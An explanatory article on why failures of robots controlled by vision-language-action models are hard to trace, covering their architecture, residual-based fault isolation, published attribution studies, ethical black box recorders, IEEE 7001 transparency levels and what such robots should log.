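# Transparency and traceability in robots built on foundation models: what can and cannot be explained after a failure

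## What is a robot built on foundation models, and what would explain its failure?

A robot built on foundation models gets its movements from a large neural network rather than from step-by-step instructions written by engineers. A foundation model is a network that developers train on broad data, such as text and images from the web, and then adapt to many tasks. Most of these robots use an adapted network called a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary words and the robot's joint positions, and outputs movement commands. Some of these robots already work outside the laboratory. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), an announcement from the VLA developer Physical Intelligence, describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck on a commercial job with no operator inside.

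When a robot built on foundation models drops, misses or hits something, the cause could lie anywhere between the camera and the motor, so this section starts by describing the robot's parts.

### From the camera to the motor

Suppose that a robot arm stands at a table and receives the instruction "put the black bowl on the plate". The task is a standard one. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for testing robot policies, contains several variants of it. (A policy, in this field, is whatever maps a robot's observations to its next actions. Here it is usually a VLA.)

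The robot's observations come from cameras, which record the scene, and joint sensors, which measure the arm's current posture. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes household robots with two arms, a wheeled base and four cameras, one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist. The step that picks the next subtask uses all four images, but the step that generates movement does not use the backward camera's image. Something visible only to the backward camera can therefore affect the robot's movement only by changing the subtask.

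The next part is an optional planner, a language model that breaks a long job into short steps. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, plans the steps, calls tools such as web search, and leaves motor execution to whichever VLA the developer has attached (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). It can also track progress from video, but only roughly. In Google's tests, it assigned frames to the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time.

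The VLA π0.5 (its developers pronounce it "pi oh five") needs no separate planner. The same network first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates a movement to go with it. Write o for the observation, ℓ for the instruction, s for the subtask text and a for the movement. Black and colleagues factor the model's output like this:

p(a, s | o, ℓ) = p(s | o, ℓ) × p(a | o, s)

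The instruction ℓ does not appear in the last factor, so the original request affects the movement only through the subtask text, which people can read. If the request was for the bowl and the subtask text is "pick up the plate", an investigator has found an error that arose before the robot moved.

OpenVLA, a VLA from 2024, uses a language model to produce movement by treating actions as words. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), two vision encoders (networks that turn an image into lists of numbers) process a single camera picture, and a small network converts the result into a form that the language model Llama 2 accepts. Llama 2 then predicts seven tokens, the units in which it normally produces text. Each token stands for one dimension of the next action, which consists of shifts and rotations of the hand and the state of the gripper. The developers divided the range of each dimension in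 the training data, excluding the most extreme 1% at either end, into 256 equal bins. They then overwrote the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with these bins. Software turns the predicted tokens back into numbers for the robot, and the whole cycle runs about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

This design lets developers reuse the training methods of language models, as *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) points out. But producing tokens one after another is slow for a robot that has to react in real time. π0.5 therefore adds an action expert, a separate and smaller set of weights that generates movement from the internal state of the vision-language part. Its method is flow matching. In training, the developers take a demonstrated movement a and some random noise ω, and mix them:

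x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The action expert learns to predict the difference between noise and movement from the mixture, the images and the text. At run time there is no demonstration, so the expert starts with fresh noise and removes part of the predicted difference in each of ten steps until a usable movement is left. Different noise can give a different movement from the same images and text, so reproducing a failure exactly also requires the original noise.

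The action expert outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands produced together. *π0* (2024), the paper on π0.5's predecessor, sets the length at 50 actions. The π0.5 household robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk of that length would last one second. Arm and gripper commands in a chunk follow a single schedule. If the arm lags, the command to close the gripper still comes on time, unless a new chunk has replaced the old one by then.

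Below the VLA sits the low-level controller, conventional software that turns movement commands into motor currents or torques. Black and colleagues use proportional-derivative (PD) controllers, about the simplest kind there is. For a joint at angle q with target q*, the controller applies an effort

u = K₁(q* − q) − K₂v

where v is the joint's speed and K₁ and K₂ are constants that an engineer sets. The first term pulls the joint toward its target and the second damps the motion. Since the pull shrinks as the gap closes, a constant load for which nothing compensates, such as a heavy tool, can hold the arm slightly off target indefinitely. Nothing else stands between the network and the motors on these robots: Black and colleagues use no trajectory planning and no collision detection.

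A robot's behaviour also depends on its body. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys what engineers still have to do when they put a shared model on a particular robot: connect plans to the robot's skills, calibrate it and align its control interface, get contact and force right, and provide for safe stopping and recovery. Two robots given the same command to move the hand a certain distance can behave differently, because a different gripper or base changes how they touch the object. None of the 21 systems and groups of methods in the survey had safety and recovery as the main work remaining. Domae and colleagues interpret this as neglect and warn that it doesn't mean the problem is solved.

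Finally, the chain is a loop. After the arm moves, the cameras record the changed scene, and the policy computes its next chunk from those images. Some systems also use older images. Physical Intelligence, for example, gave its models short-term and long-term memory in March 2026. In such systems, the movement at the moment of failure may depend on something that left the camera's view minutes earlier.

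### The systems of late 2026

OpenVLA and π0.5 are no longer the newest VLAs, but they matter here because outsiders can download them and much of the published work on how VLAs fail uses them or their close relatives. Both are only partly open. The public version of π0.5 includes the action expert, but according to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* documentation, Physical Intelligence did not release the subtask prediction, the only readable step in the formula above. OpenVLA's developers published their code, weights and robot data, but they built the model on three pretrained networks whose training data are not public.

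The current commercial systems are more closed. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA. On the product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind pairs it with an embodied-reasoning model for planning and lists a lighter VLA that runs on the robot. By contrast, in October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model on the company's computers, and run it from the cloud. Some early users had trouble with their network connections, so the network is another possible cause to check after a failure.

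Designs are changing too. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released with open weights on 9 November 2026, is a world action model, which predicts how the scene will change as well as generating actions. This could help an investigator, who can compare the prediction with what happened. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports average success of 71% over 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five, which still leaves about one failed attempt in twenty. NEO-VLA followed a week later. According to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), it has no separate vision encoder and feeds pixels almost directly into the main network, so no distinct component handles vision.

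### The bowl that the gripper missed

The arm at the table might fail by closing its gripper a few centimetres short of the black bowl. Real arms have done much the same. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's internal activity while a physical arm picked up a block. They then moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres and replayed the recorded activity in new runs. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the block's old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and closed on nothing otherwise.

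What might have gone wrong with the bowl? There are at least three candidates:

- **Perception.** The network misjudged where the bowl was. The arm went exactly where the commands sent it, and the commands were for the wrong place.
- **Decision.** The network's internal state had the bowl in the right place, but the command to close the gripper came too early in the approach.
- **Execution.** The commands were good and the arm did not reach the commanded position, perhaps because of a weak motor or a load on the wrist.

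The three kinds of failure can look identical on video, and they can also be mistaken for one another in the robot's own data. If the arm lags but the "close" command arrives on schedule, the hand closes before it is in place, which looks like a decision to close too early. A constant error in a joint sensor is worse, because the measured position matches the commanded one while the real hand is somewhere else, and the failure is then blamed on perception.

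Correcting one moment of the run may not prevent the failure either. Ko (2026) observes in *From Concepts to Actual Causes* that a policy can undo a repair at later steps. If the repair stops a gripper short of its goal, the policy can move it toward that goal again, and the failure still happens. With the bowl, an investigator might correct a single chunk that aimed at the wrong place, and the next chunk could steer the hand back there.

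### Five questions after a failure

"Why did it fail?" runs together several questions, and they call for different evidence.

1. **What happened?** The answer is a chronicle of images, commands, measured positions and times. For the bowl, it would give the distance between hand and bowl at the moment the gripper received its command to close.
2. **At which stage did it go wrong?** This is fault attribution, the assignment of a failure to the part or condition that produced it. Engineers of conventional robots often work from residuals, the differences between measured values and those that a model of the healthy machine predicts. That can expose an arm that falls short of its target. It is much less help in separating perception from decision, since both happen inside one network.
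3. **Why did the model compute that?** Suppose the commands were bad. One can then ask which internal computation produced them, and researchers have tools for looking, among them sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal numbers as features that people can often name.
4. **What in the training led to it?** Perhaps the bowl stood a little nearer to the robot in most demonstrations. But the candidates are many. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 recorded robot attempts, on top of whatever went into its pretrained parts. In the first phase of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household work.
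5. **Who answers for it?** One company may have trained the base model, another supplied the demonstrations for fine-tuning, a third built the arm and a fourth calibrated it. Ko notes that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems, which can include autonomous robots, to investigate serious incidents and take corrective action.

An investigator can answer one of these questions without answering the others. If the measured arm position is well short of the commanded one and the sensors are working correctly, the owner can repair the arm without knowing anything about the network's internals. An investigator may also establish that the network produced a bad command without knowing why it did. Grant and colleagues think this second situation is the normal one. They argue that engineers can directly inspect the control models of a traditional robot, but have no principled way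 to find out why a VLA-driven robot failed beyond watching what it does.

Four terms that people often use interchangeably have different meanings here. Transparency, the broadest, is the degree to which people can find out what a system did and how it works. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through records to the inputs, software versions and data that led to it. Interpretability is the study of what a network computes internally, in terms people can understand. An explanation is an answer to a particular "why" question, and it can be false.

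A robot can have one of these properties and lack another. Anyone can download OpenVLA and study its weights, but if the arm's owner kept no log, nobody can trace a particular failure. The operator of a cloud-hosted model could log every command with the exact model version, which matters because Physical Intelligence says it can rapidly update the models behind its service. Outsiders would still have no way to examine the network that issued the commands.

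### Why robots fail and why this one did

Explanations also differ in scope. A general explanation describes how a model usually behaves, and a singular one accounts for a particular event. Good general explanations of VLA failures already exist. Grant and colleagues cite tests on LIBERO in which small shifts in object positions cut the success rate of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to 38% at best, although fine-tuned VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time when nothing has moved. Their own experiments suggest that this happens because these policies tend to tie a movement to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

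If someone had moved the bowl that morning, the general finding makes a perception fault more likely, but it does not show that one occurred. A worn gear could have stopped the arm short of the bowl, and the statistics for VLAs would still be true. A one-time fault, such as a snagged cable, can also fully explain a single miss without being evidence about VLAs in general.

The two kinds of explanation also serve different purposes. A developer deciding what data to collect next wants to know what usually goes wrong. An injured person, an insurer or a regulator wants to know what caused this particular failure. So does an engineer who hopes to make a targeted repair, because retraining the whole model is expensive and, as Ko points out, may leave the underlying fault in place. In a position paper with a toy example but no experiments on real robots, Ko argues that interpretability research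 mostly produces general claims, while explaining an incident requires a claim about that one case.

A singular explanation depends on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. Here, we need to know whether the fingers would have closed around the bowl if the network had located it correctly and the arm, noise and table had been the same. The video cannot show this because it records only the failed run. Someone has to rerun the attempt with that one thing changed, on the robot or in a sufficiently faithful simulator.

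## Why is a fault harder to trace than in conventional robot software?

Engineers of conventional robots can often locate a fault without rerunning the failed attempt. They compare what each part of the robot did with what it would have done if it were working properly, and look for where the two differ. This requires a measurement and a prediction for each part. With a vision-language-action model (VLA), engineers have neither for much of what happens between the camera and the movement command.

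### Finding a fault with residuals

The basic quantity is the residual,

r = y − ŷ(u)

where y is a measured output, u stands for the known inputs, and ŷ(u) is the output that a model of the healthy system predicts from those inputs. For an arm, u might be the commanded position of the hand and y the measured one. In a healthy arm r stays close to zero.

In the method described in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Varga, 2019), software then computes the size of the residual, θ = ‖r‖, and compares it with a threshold τ. If θ exceeds τ, the residual has "fired" and the engineer has detected a fault. Fault isolation, or finding out which fault it is, takes several residuals that respond to different faults.

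Noise makes the threshold a compromise, because a low one sets off false alarms and a high one misses small faults. Jung (2020), in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, gives a common way around this, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up small deviations over time:

T_t = max(0, T_{t−1} + r_t − ν)

Here r_t is the size of the residual at step t and ν is an allowance for ordinary noise. Suppose an arm lags by 3 mm, the allowance is 2 mm, and the alarm goes off when the total passes 20 mm. No single reading looks alarming, but the total grows by 1 mm per step and sets off the alarm at step 21, which takes less than half a second at 50 steps a second.

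Isolating a fault depends on which residuals respond to which faults. In Jung's definitions, a residual is sensitive to a fault if the fault makes the residual nonzero, and a fault f_i is isolable from a fault f_j if some residual is sensitive to f_i but not to f_j. Engineers record these sensitivities in a fault signature matrix, with a row for each residual and a column for each fault.

Take a conventional arm that reaches for the black bowl. A camera module computes the bowl's position, a planner picks the point where the hand should close, and a motor moves the hand there. Suppose that a second camera, which we know to be working, also measures the bowl. Along one direction, the engineer can compute three residuals:

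r₁ = position from the camera module − position from the second camera

r₂ = planned grasp point − position from the camera module

r₃ = measured hand position − planned grasp point

The predictions here are simple. A healthy camera module agrees with the second camera, a healthy planner aims at the position it receives, and a healthy motor brings the hand to the planned point. The fault signature matrix is then:

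| | Camera fault | Planner fault | Motor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the bowl is at 40 cm and the hand closes at 37 cm. If the camera module put the bowl at 37 cm and everything after it worked, r₁ is −3 cm and the other two are zero. If the camera module reported 40 cm but the planner chose 37 cm, r₂ is −3 cm. If the plan was right and the hand stopped short, r₃ is −3 cm. The total miss is always r₁ + r₂ + r₃, and the engineer finds the fault by splitting that total into its parts.

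Tracing the fault depends largely on the zero for a camera fault in the second row. Because r₂ compares the planner's output with the position the planner actually received, a camera error isn't mistaken for a planner error.

How well faults can be told apart depends on the number of measurements. Varga (2018), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS)*, a guide to software for designing such tests, calls a matrix weakly isolating if all its columns differ, and strongly isolating if it can separate any number of simultaneous faults. For the linear systems he treats, strong isolation generally requires at least as many measurements as there are faults and unknown disturbances together. The bowl example just meets this requirement, with four measurements (two camera readings, the planned point and the hand position), three possible faults, and one unknown, the bowl's true position.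 If the second camera can also fail, four measurements are too few. Its column in the matrix would be 1, 0, 0, the same as the first camera's, and only another measurement of the bowl could separate the two faults. Varga notes that many practical systems lack the measurements for strong isolation, so engineers have to assume, for example, that faults occur one at a time.

### Messages between modules

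The bowl example also assumes that an engineer can read the numbers passing between the modules. In conventional robot software this is usually easy. Much of that software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework that divides a robot's program into nodes. Each node is a separate process that does one job, such as reading a laser scanner or planning a path. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a node publishes messages on a named topic and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. Each message has a fixed type and fixed fields. An engineer who wants the bowl's position can subscribe to its topic and compute r₁ and r₂ without changing the camera module or the planner.

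Even in conventional robot software, tracing a fault is harder than the matrix suggests, because the fault can lie between modules that each work as written. Chen and colleagues confirmed 364 such interaction bugs in ten active ROS projects and analysed a random sample of 121. Of these, 83 (68.6%) arose between software components, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its environment.

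A typical bug is a name mismatch. If the laser scanner's node publishes on a topic called "laser_scan" and the mapping node subscribes to "scan", the mapping node receives nothing, although neither node is defective by itself. In one real case, software converted camera data with the wrong calibration, so a flat floor appeared as a slope. In another, a cancel request from the user interface crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving after it had hit an obstacle. Developers who connect components have to respect assumptions that are often neither documented nor checked automatically. According to *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024), the resulting errors may be discovered only when the robot is in the field.

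A matrix with one column per module can't represent any of this. Still, for the bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, the search ended at a definite cause, such as a wrong name, a missing initialisation or two callbacks that blocked each other. Their taxonomy lists 21 such root causes, and 22 recurring kinds of repair fixed 73 of the 121 bugs. However, the sample makes faults in conventional software look easier to trace than they are, because Chen and colleagues left out bugs that had no available fix or that they could not fully understand. We therefore can't use their figures to estimate how often developers fail to find a cause. Even in this sample, they could establish how the bug affected the robot's behaviour in only 86 cases.

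They also listed root causes in code and configuration separately from effects on the robot. Any of several defects may cause a robot to misjudge its own position, and the engineer reasons from that effect back to the cause. With a VLA, researchers often have only the list of effects.

### What a VLA takes away

Let a VLA replace both the camera module and the planner in the bowl example. Images go in, commands for the hand come out, and no part in between outputs a bowl position. The engineer can no longer compute r₁ and r₂. What is left is their sum, the difference between the commanded point and the second camera's measurement:

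| | Perception fault | Decision fault | Motor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two columns are now identical. A better threshold or a longer CUSUM test won't separate them, because the measurement that distinguished them no longer exists. By Varga's count, three measurements remain for three faults and one unknown. A motor fault can still be isolated, at least in theory, because the low-level controller still receives explicit commands.

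π0.5's subtask text restores a little of what is lost, because it can reveal a wrong choice of object. But it doesn't give the object's position, so it can't settle whether the network misjudged where the bowl was or closed the gripper too early.

An investigator may be able to decode the bowl's position from the network's activations, and researchers are trying to do this. But the planner in the example has no information about the bowl except the position it receives in a ROS message, while a VLA's movement may depend on other information about the bowl in the network rather than on the decoded position.

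Neural networks can be used to trace faults when each one models a known part of the system. Jung tested neural networks as residual generators on an engine. Each network's structure follows the physical equations for part of the engine's air path, and he trained them only on data from healthy operation. A residual that fires therefore points to the part its network models, and this can work even for a kind of fault that nobody had anticipated. In a VLA, however, engineers don't know in advance which part of the network stands for which part of the task.

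The prediction ŷ is missing as well. In the bowl example, the planner's specification is one line long: aim at the position you receive. Developers of a VLA supply demonstrations instead of such a specification, and many different movements would pick up the bowl equally well. If an engineer takes one good movement as the prediction and subtracts it from another, the residual is nonzero even though there is no fault. It is easy to check whether the robot ended up holding the bowl, but a fault anywhere in the chain can make that check fail, so it doesn't locate the fault.

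The word "fault" is also hard to apply to a VLA. Varga's guide describes a fault as an unexpected variation in a physical parameter or variable that pushes the system outside its normal operating limits. A VLA can reach for the wrong spot without any such variation, using the same weights as in its successful runs and with every multiplication carried out correctly. In this respect the failure resembles a software bug, which is also present from the start. But a developer who finds a bug can usually point to the wrong line and say what it should have been, and nobody can yet do this for most of a VLA's weights.

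Those weights also support many abilities. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a single VLA both drives a robot across a simulated kitchen and moves its arm to grasp things, with only the instruction changing between the two. An engineer who traces a failure in a conventional robot to the navigation module can repair that module and leave the rest alone. This system has no separate navigation module, so retraining the VLA to navigate better could also change how it grasps.

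### Errors that change what comes next

A robot's mistake changes what its cameras record from then on. This happens in conventional robots too, but an engineer can still check each of their modules against the input it received. A VLA works best in scenes that resemble the demonstrations it learned from. A small miss can move the hand to a position that the demonstrators rarely visited, where the next command is more likely to be wrong. This is called compounding error, because each further command is then more likely to be wrong than the one before.

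In a toy model, suppose a policy makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps. If it always recovers immediately, the expected number of bad steps is εT. If the first error spoils every step that follows, it is roughly εT²/2. With ε = 1/1000 and T = 100, that is 0.1 bad steps in the first case and about 5 in the second. Real policies fall in between because they often recover.

Wang and colleagues' VLA succeeded in 80% of short, single-skill tasks. They then had a language model, Kimi K3, direct it through 20 longer household tasks with 2 to 15 subtasks each. If every subtask succeeded independently 80% of the time, a task with H subtasks would succeed with probability 0.8^H, which is 64% for two subtasks and under 4% for fifteen. The expected success rate averaged over the 20 tasks would be 41.0%. The system achieved 19%, even though it could retry failed subtasks.

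So the subtasks do not behave like independent trials with an 80% chance each. One likely reason is that errors compound. For example, a robot that parks slightly too far from the counter makes the next grasp much harder. But the language model also chose wrong targets, and subtasks in the middle of a long job may be harder than the ones in the 80% test. We can't tell from the comparison how much each factor contributed.

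The end of the recording may show an investigator only the after-effects of a mistake. If the hand fumbles at the counter for the last half minute, the robot's base may have stopped in the wrong place earlier. The investigator has to work backwards and decide which error to count.

### Sorting failures by stage

Wang and colleagues had to make that decision for 81 failed episodes, which makes their study a good test of how far attribution by stage still works. In their hybrid system, Kimi K3 reads the task, observes the scene and issues a short instruction in words. The VLA then controls the robot for 350 steps, after which the language model observes the scene again and chooses whether to continue, retry or move on. The instructions are readable, so an investigator can compare input with output in at least one place.

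They ran each of the 20 tasks five times. For every failed episode, reviewers looked for errors and discarded any that the robot corrected within its next three attempts or at any later point. Of the remaining errors that prevented success, they counted the earliest as the primary failure. If the robot never grasped an object but later went through the motions of placing it, the primary failure is grasping. If the arm could not reach because the base had stopped in a bad place, the primary failure is base positioning.

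By this rule, 17 failures (21.0%) belonged to task planning, 21 (25.9%) to navigation and base positioning, and 43 (53.1%) to manipulation. OpenAI's coding agent Codex suggested labels in three separate runs per episode, and human reviewers checked them. On a random sample of 30 episodes, three reviewers agreed unanimously on 26. Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. With eleven finer categories, such as "unstable grasp or slippage", they agreed on 24 of 30.

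These high figures show that trained people can apply the rule consistently, but not that the rule finds the cause. Three people who all follow the convention of choosing the earliest error will agree whether or not that error is what mattered. The categories also follow phases of the task that are visible on video, and agreement can drop sharply where the boundary is harder to see. When three researchers working with Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the kind of work still needed on a new robot, they reached a κ of only 0.33, mostly because they could not agree where aligning the controls ends and handling contact begins. They were sorting methods rather than failures, but someone investigating a failed grasp may have to make the same distinction.

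Wang and colleagues also ran a more informative test of the labels than counting agreement. They left the VLA unchanged and added tools for particular stages: summaries of demonstrations and a visual memory for planning, a check and correction of the base position for navigation, and a correction of the hand's position for manipulation. If the labels are accurate, each tool should mostly rescue episodes with the matching label. Adding the tools one after another turned 40 failures into successes, and 29 of these had the label that the new tool was meant to address. The correction of the base position rescued 15 episodes, of which 11 had failed at navigation and none at planning. Some of this is luck, since 12 episodes that had succeeded failed after a tool was added. Even so, the labels are of some use to an engineer because they help predict which repair will work.

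The full set of tools raised success from 19 to 47 episodes out of 100. What happened to the original failures is more awkward for the rule:

| Original label | Succeeded with all tools | Failed at planning | Failed at navigation | Failed at manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (17) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Navigation (21) | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Manipulation (43) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Twelve of the 38 episodes that had failed at planning or navigation now got further and failed at manipulation, so removing the earliest error was apparently not enough to save them. That error came first and did stop the robot in the original attempt, but in some cases the robot might have failed without it, for example by dropping the bowl. The rule names one error by convention, while a fuller account would list both.

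Picking the earliest error also tends to attribute failures to the early stages, because planning comes before navigation and navigation before grasping. Manipulation still accounted for more than half of the failures, so its share probably understates how often the VLA would fail at the final step. The rule also leaves out every error that the robot corrected. This is a reasonable way to count failures, but a corrected error may have pushed an object out of place or used up time that the robot needed later.

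### Where the sorting stops

The reviewers could look up the true position of every object in the simulator, along with the video, the robot's state and the language model's decisions. The system had no access to this information while it ran. An investigator in a real kitchen would have to work out from video where the bowl was and whether the fingers touched it, and would presumably leave more cases unresolved.

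Even with perfect knowledge of the scene, failures can be traced to the VLA but not to a specific fault inside it. The VLA was moving the arm during the 43 manipulation failures. The same network drives the base, so the 21 navigation failures can also be attributed to it, at least in the sense that it was in control. Together, these account for 64 of the 81 failures, or 79%, all within one set of weights. The "manipulation" category is also broad. Wang and colleagues include in it errors in locating the target, misaligned grasps and inaccurate positioning of the hand, so all three explanations for the missed bowl (perception, decision and execution) would get the same label.

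The finer categories don't show what went wrong inside the network either. "Empty grasp", "object dropped during transport" and "incorrect object placement" describe what the robot did, which Chen and colleagues would call effects. They also listed causes, which led a developer to a line of code or configuration, but there is no equivalent list here.

Designers can make faults easier to trace by adding another point where one component passes readable output to the next, and this doesn't have to reduce performance. On new versions of the 20 tasks, the hybrid system with all its tools succeeded 49% of the time, against 45% for Xiaomi Robotics 1, the best of the compared VLAs that control the robot directly from the original instruction. This suggests that a robot doesn't have to be a single network to perform well. It doesn't show which design is better in general, because the two systems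 had different training and the hybrid used a large language model to manage its retries.

### Grasp or plan?

*Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a hand-off in the middle of manipulation. The system first selects a grasp, defined by an explicit position, orientation and opening width for the gripper. A separate policy, which can be a VLA, then carries out the rest of the task with the object in hand. After a failure, investigators have to determine whether the grasp or what came after it was at fault.

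This is hard to tell from a single run, because a poor grasp often shows up later as a clumsy movement. Xu and colleagues therefore used repetition. In simulation they fixed a grasp g, ran the second policy K = 100 times with small random variations, and computed the share of runs that ended in success:

q(g) = (number of successes) / K

They first set aside grasps that were plainly unsuitable for the task, such as one that covered the tip of a hook the robot had to pull something with. If q(g) was at least 0.8, the grasp usually worked, so they labeled the remaining failures as planning failures, where "planning" covers everything after the grasp, including the policy's control of the arm. If q(g) was at most 0.2 and the object slipped or dropped, they labeled the failure as an unstable grasp. They discarded cases in between or gave them a softer label. They then trained a classifier on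 these labels to judge a new failure from one run.

The method resembles the second row of the bowl's matrix, where the engineer checks the planner against the input it received. Here the input is the grasp, and the repetitions supply the missing prediction of how a run from that grasp normally ends. But the label is based on what usually happens with a grasp. If a grasp works 85 times in 100, one of the 15 failures may have been a slip, which the rule would label a planning failure. Xu and colleagues say clearly that their labels are not ground truth about causes.

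To check the classifier, two annotators labelled 150 failures of a simulated cube-stacking task from video, without seeing its output. They agreed with each other on 143. The classifier matched the final human label in 138 of the 150 cases (92.0%), counting the three that the humans found unclear as errors. On a real robot arm, which had cameras and logs but no simulator to supply the ground truth, it matched in 49 of 58 failures (84.5%). This is encouraging because it shows that at least coarse attribution is possible outside the simulator. However, both annotators had helped design the method and were judging what is visible on video, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

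Xu and colleagues also used the labels for repair, to decide whether a failure should change the choice of grasps or the policy that follows. Averaged over two simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of a policy trained by reinforcement learning from 31.8% to 76.7%. When they shuffled the labels among the failures and kept everything else the same, the success rate was 24.0%, lower than before any repair. So an attribution can be good enough to act on without being a full causal explanation, but a wrong one can make performance worse.

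The method can't recognise a fault that its designers left out. Jung's residuals can flag an unknown fault because they only test for departures from healthy behaviour, but the classifier of Xu and colleagues always outputs an unsuitable grasp, an unstable grasp or a planning failure as the cause. The human annotators could also answer "other or uncertain", and did so for 7 of the 58 failures on the real robot. Xu and colleagues warn that the classifier may attribute a severe camera, hardware or communication fault to the grasp or the plan.

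## What has to be recorded, and what have real investigations established?

Xu and colleagues could attribute failures on a real robot arm because they had its camera images and logs. The owner of a robot in a kitchen or a warehouse may have neither. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots should carry such a box, equivalent to an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states.

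### A flight recorder for robots

Five years later, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft open standard for such a recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. It covers service robots that interact with people, which the paper calls social robots. The recorder keeps one entry that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, another that gives the number and dates of the stored records, and a series of time-stamped records from the running robot. The time-stamped records have fields for the commanded and actual position of each motor, sensor readings, sound clips, camera stills, user commands, and a code for each decision, with space for a reason. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't change what the robot does.

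In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left. The record contains a decision code with the reason "obstacle detected", and two of the robot's eight infrared sensors read higher than the others. An investigator can check the reason against the readings, and if the two disagree, a programmer can look up the rule that connects them. Winfield's team first tried the recorder on two robots of roughly this kind, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

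*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a log of a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is plausible for a robot with a separate module that works through explicit rules. But a VLA's internal states are activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. Even with a complete log of them, an investigator would still have to work out what they mean.

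The draft's suggested timing doesn't suit a VLA either. By default, the recorder might store motor positions once every 2 seconds and a camera image once every 10. At the π0.5 robots' rate of 50 commands a second, 100 commands would pass between motor records and 500 between images. The fields for motors, cameras and decisions are also optional. Each record ends with a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against tampering, because anyone who alters a record can compute a matching checksum.

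A broader standard, IEEE 7001-2021, applies to all autonomous systems. IEEE (2021), the engineering association that publishes it, describes its content as measurable, testable levels of transparency. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft version, which sets separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For accident investigators, each level includes the ones below it:

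| Level | What the robot or its maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that captures the situation around the robot and can play it back |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

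A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups. Level 1 for users requires a manual, so a robot with a manual and no recorder would comply. Winfield, Booth and colleagues therefore warn against describing a system only as compliant and want its level reported for each group.

A VLA-driven robot can reach level 2 with ordinary software, and level 3 if it has a planner or writes subtask text that can be logged. Level 4 is harder. In 2021 the drafters already doubted whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but still not understand its behaviour. A developer could log an explanation that the network writes for each movement, but the explanation might not reflect what produced the movement.

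### What to log on a VLA robot

A log for a VLA has two uses. Investigators need it to reconstruct what happened, and also to run the network again on the same inputs. Rerunning the network takes several items that a flight recorder has no equivalent for:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact images the model received | Software crops and resizes camera images first, so the camera's video can be fine while the model's input is wrong |
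| Instruction and subtask text | A misheard request or a wrong subtask is visible at once |
| Model version, with the code that prepares inputs and converts outputs | A supplier can update a cloud model overnight, and the same output gives a different movement if the conversion changes |
| Starting noise or random seed | Without it, a rerun may not reproduce the movement |
| Complete action chunks | They include commands that a newer chunk replaced before the robot carried them out |
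| Times of each image, model run and command | Old images and late commands become visible |
| Limits, overrides and stops by the controller | Without them, a command that safety software cut short looks like a bad command from the model |
| Joint positions and motor currents | They show whether the arm did what the commands required |
| Remote-operator input | A person may have been moving the robot |

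Some of these are easy to record incorrectly. The draft recorder stores camera stills as JPEG files, which lose fine detail, so a model rerun on them receives different pixels from the ones it originally received. A random seed reproduces the noise only if the same software draws random numbers in the same order, so storing the noise itself is safer. For models with a memory, the log has to include the whole period the memory covers.

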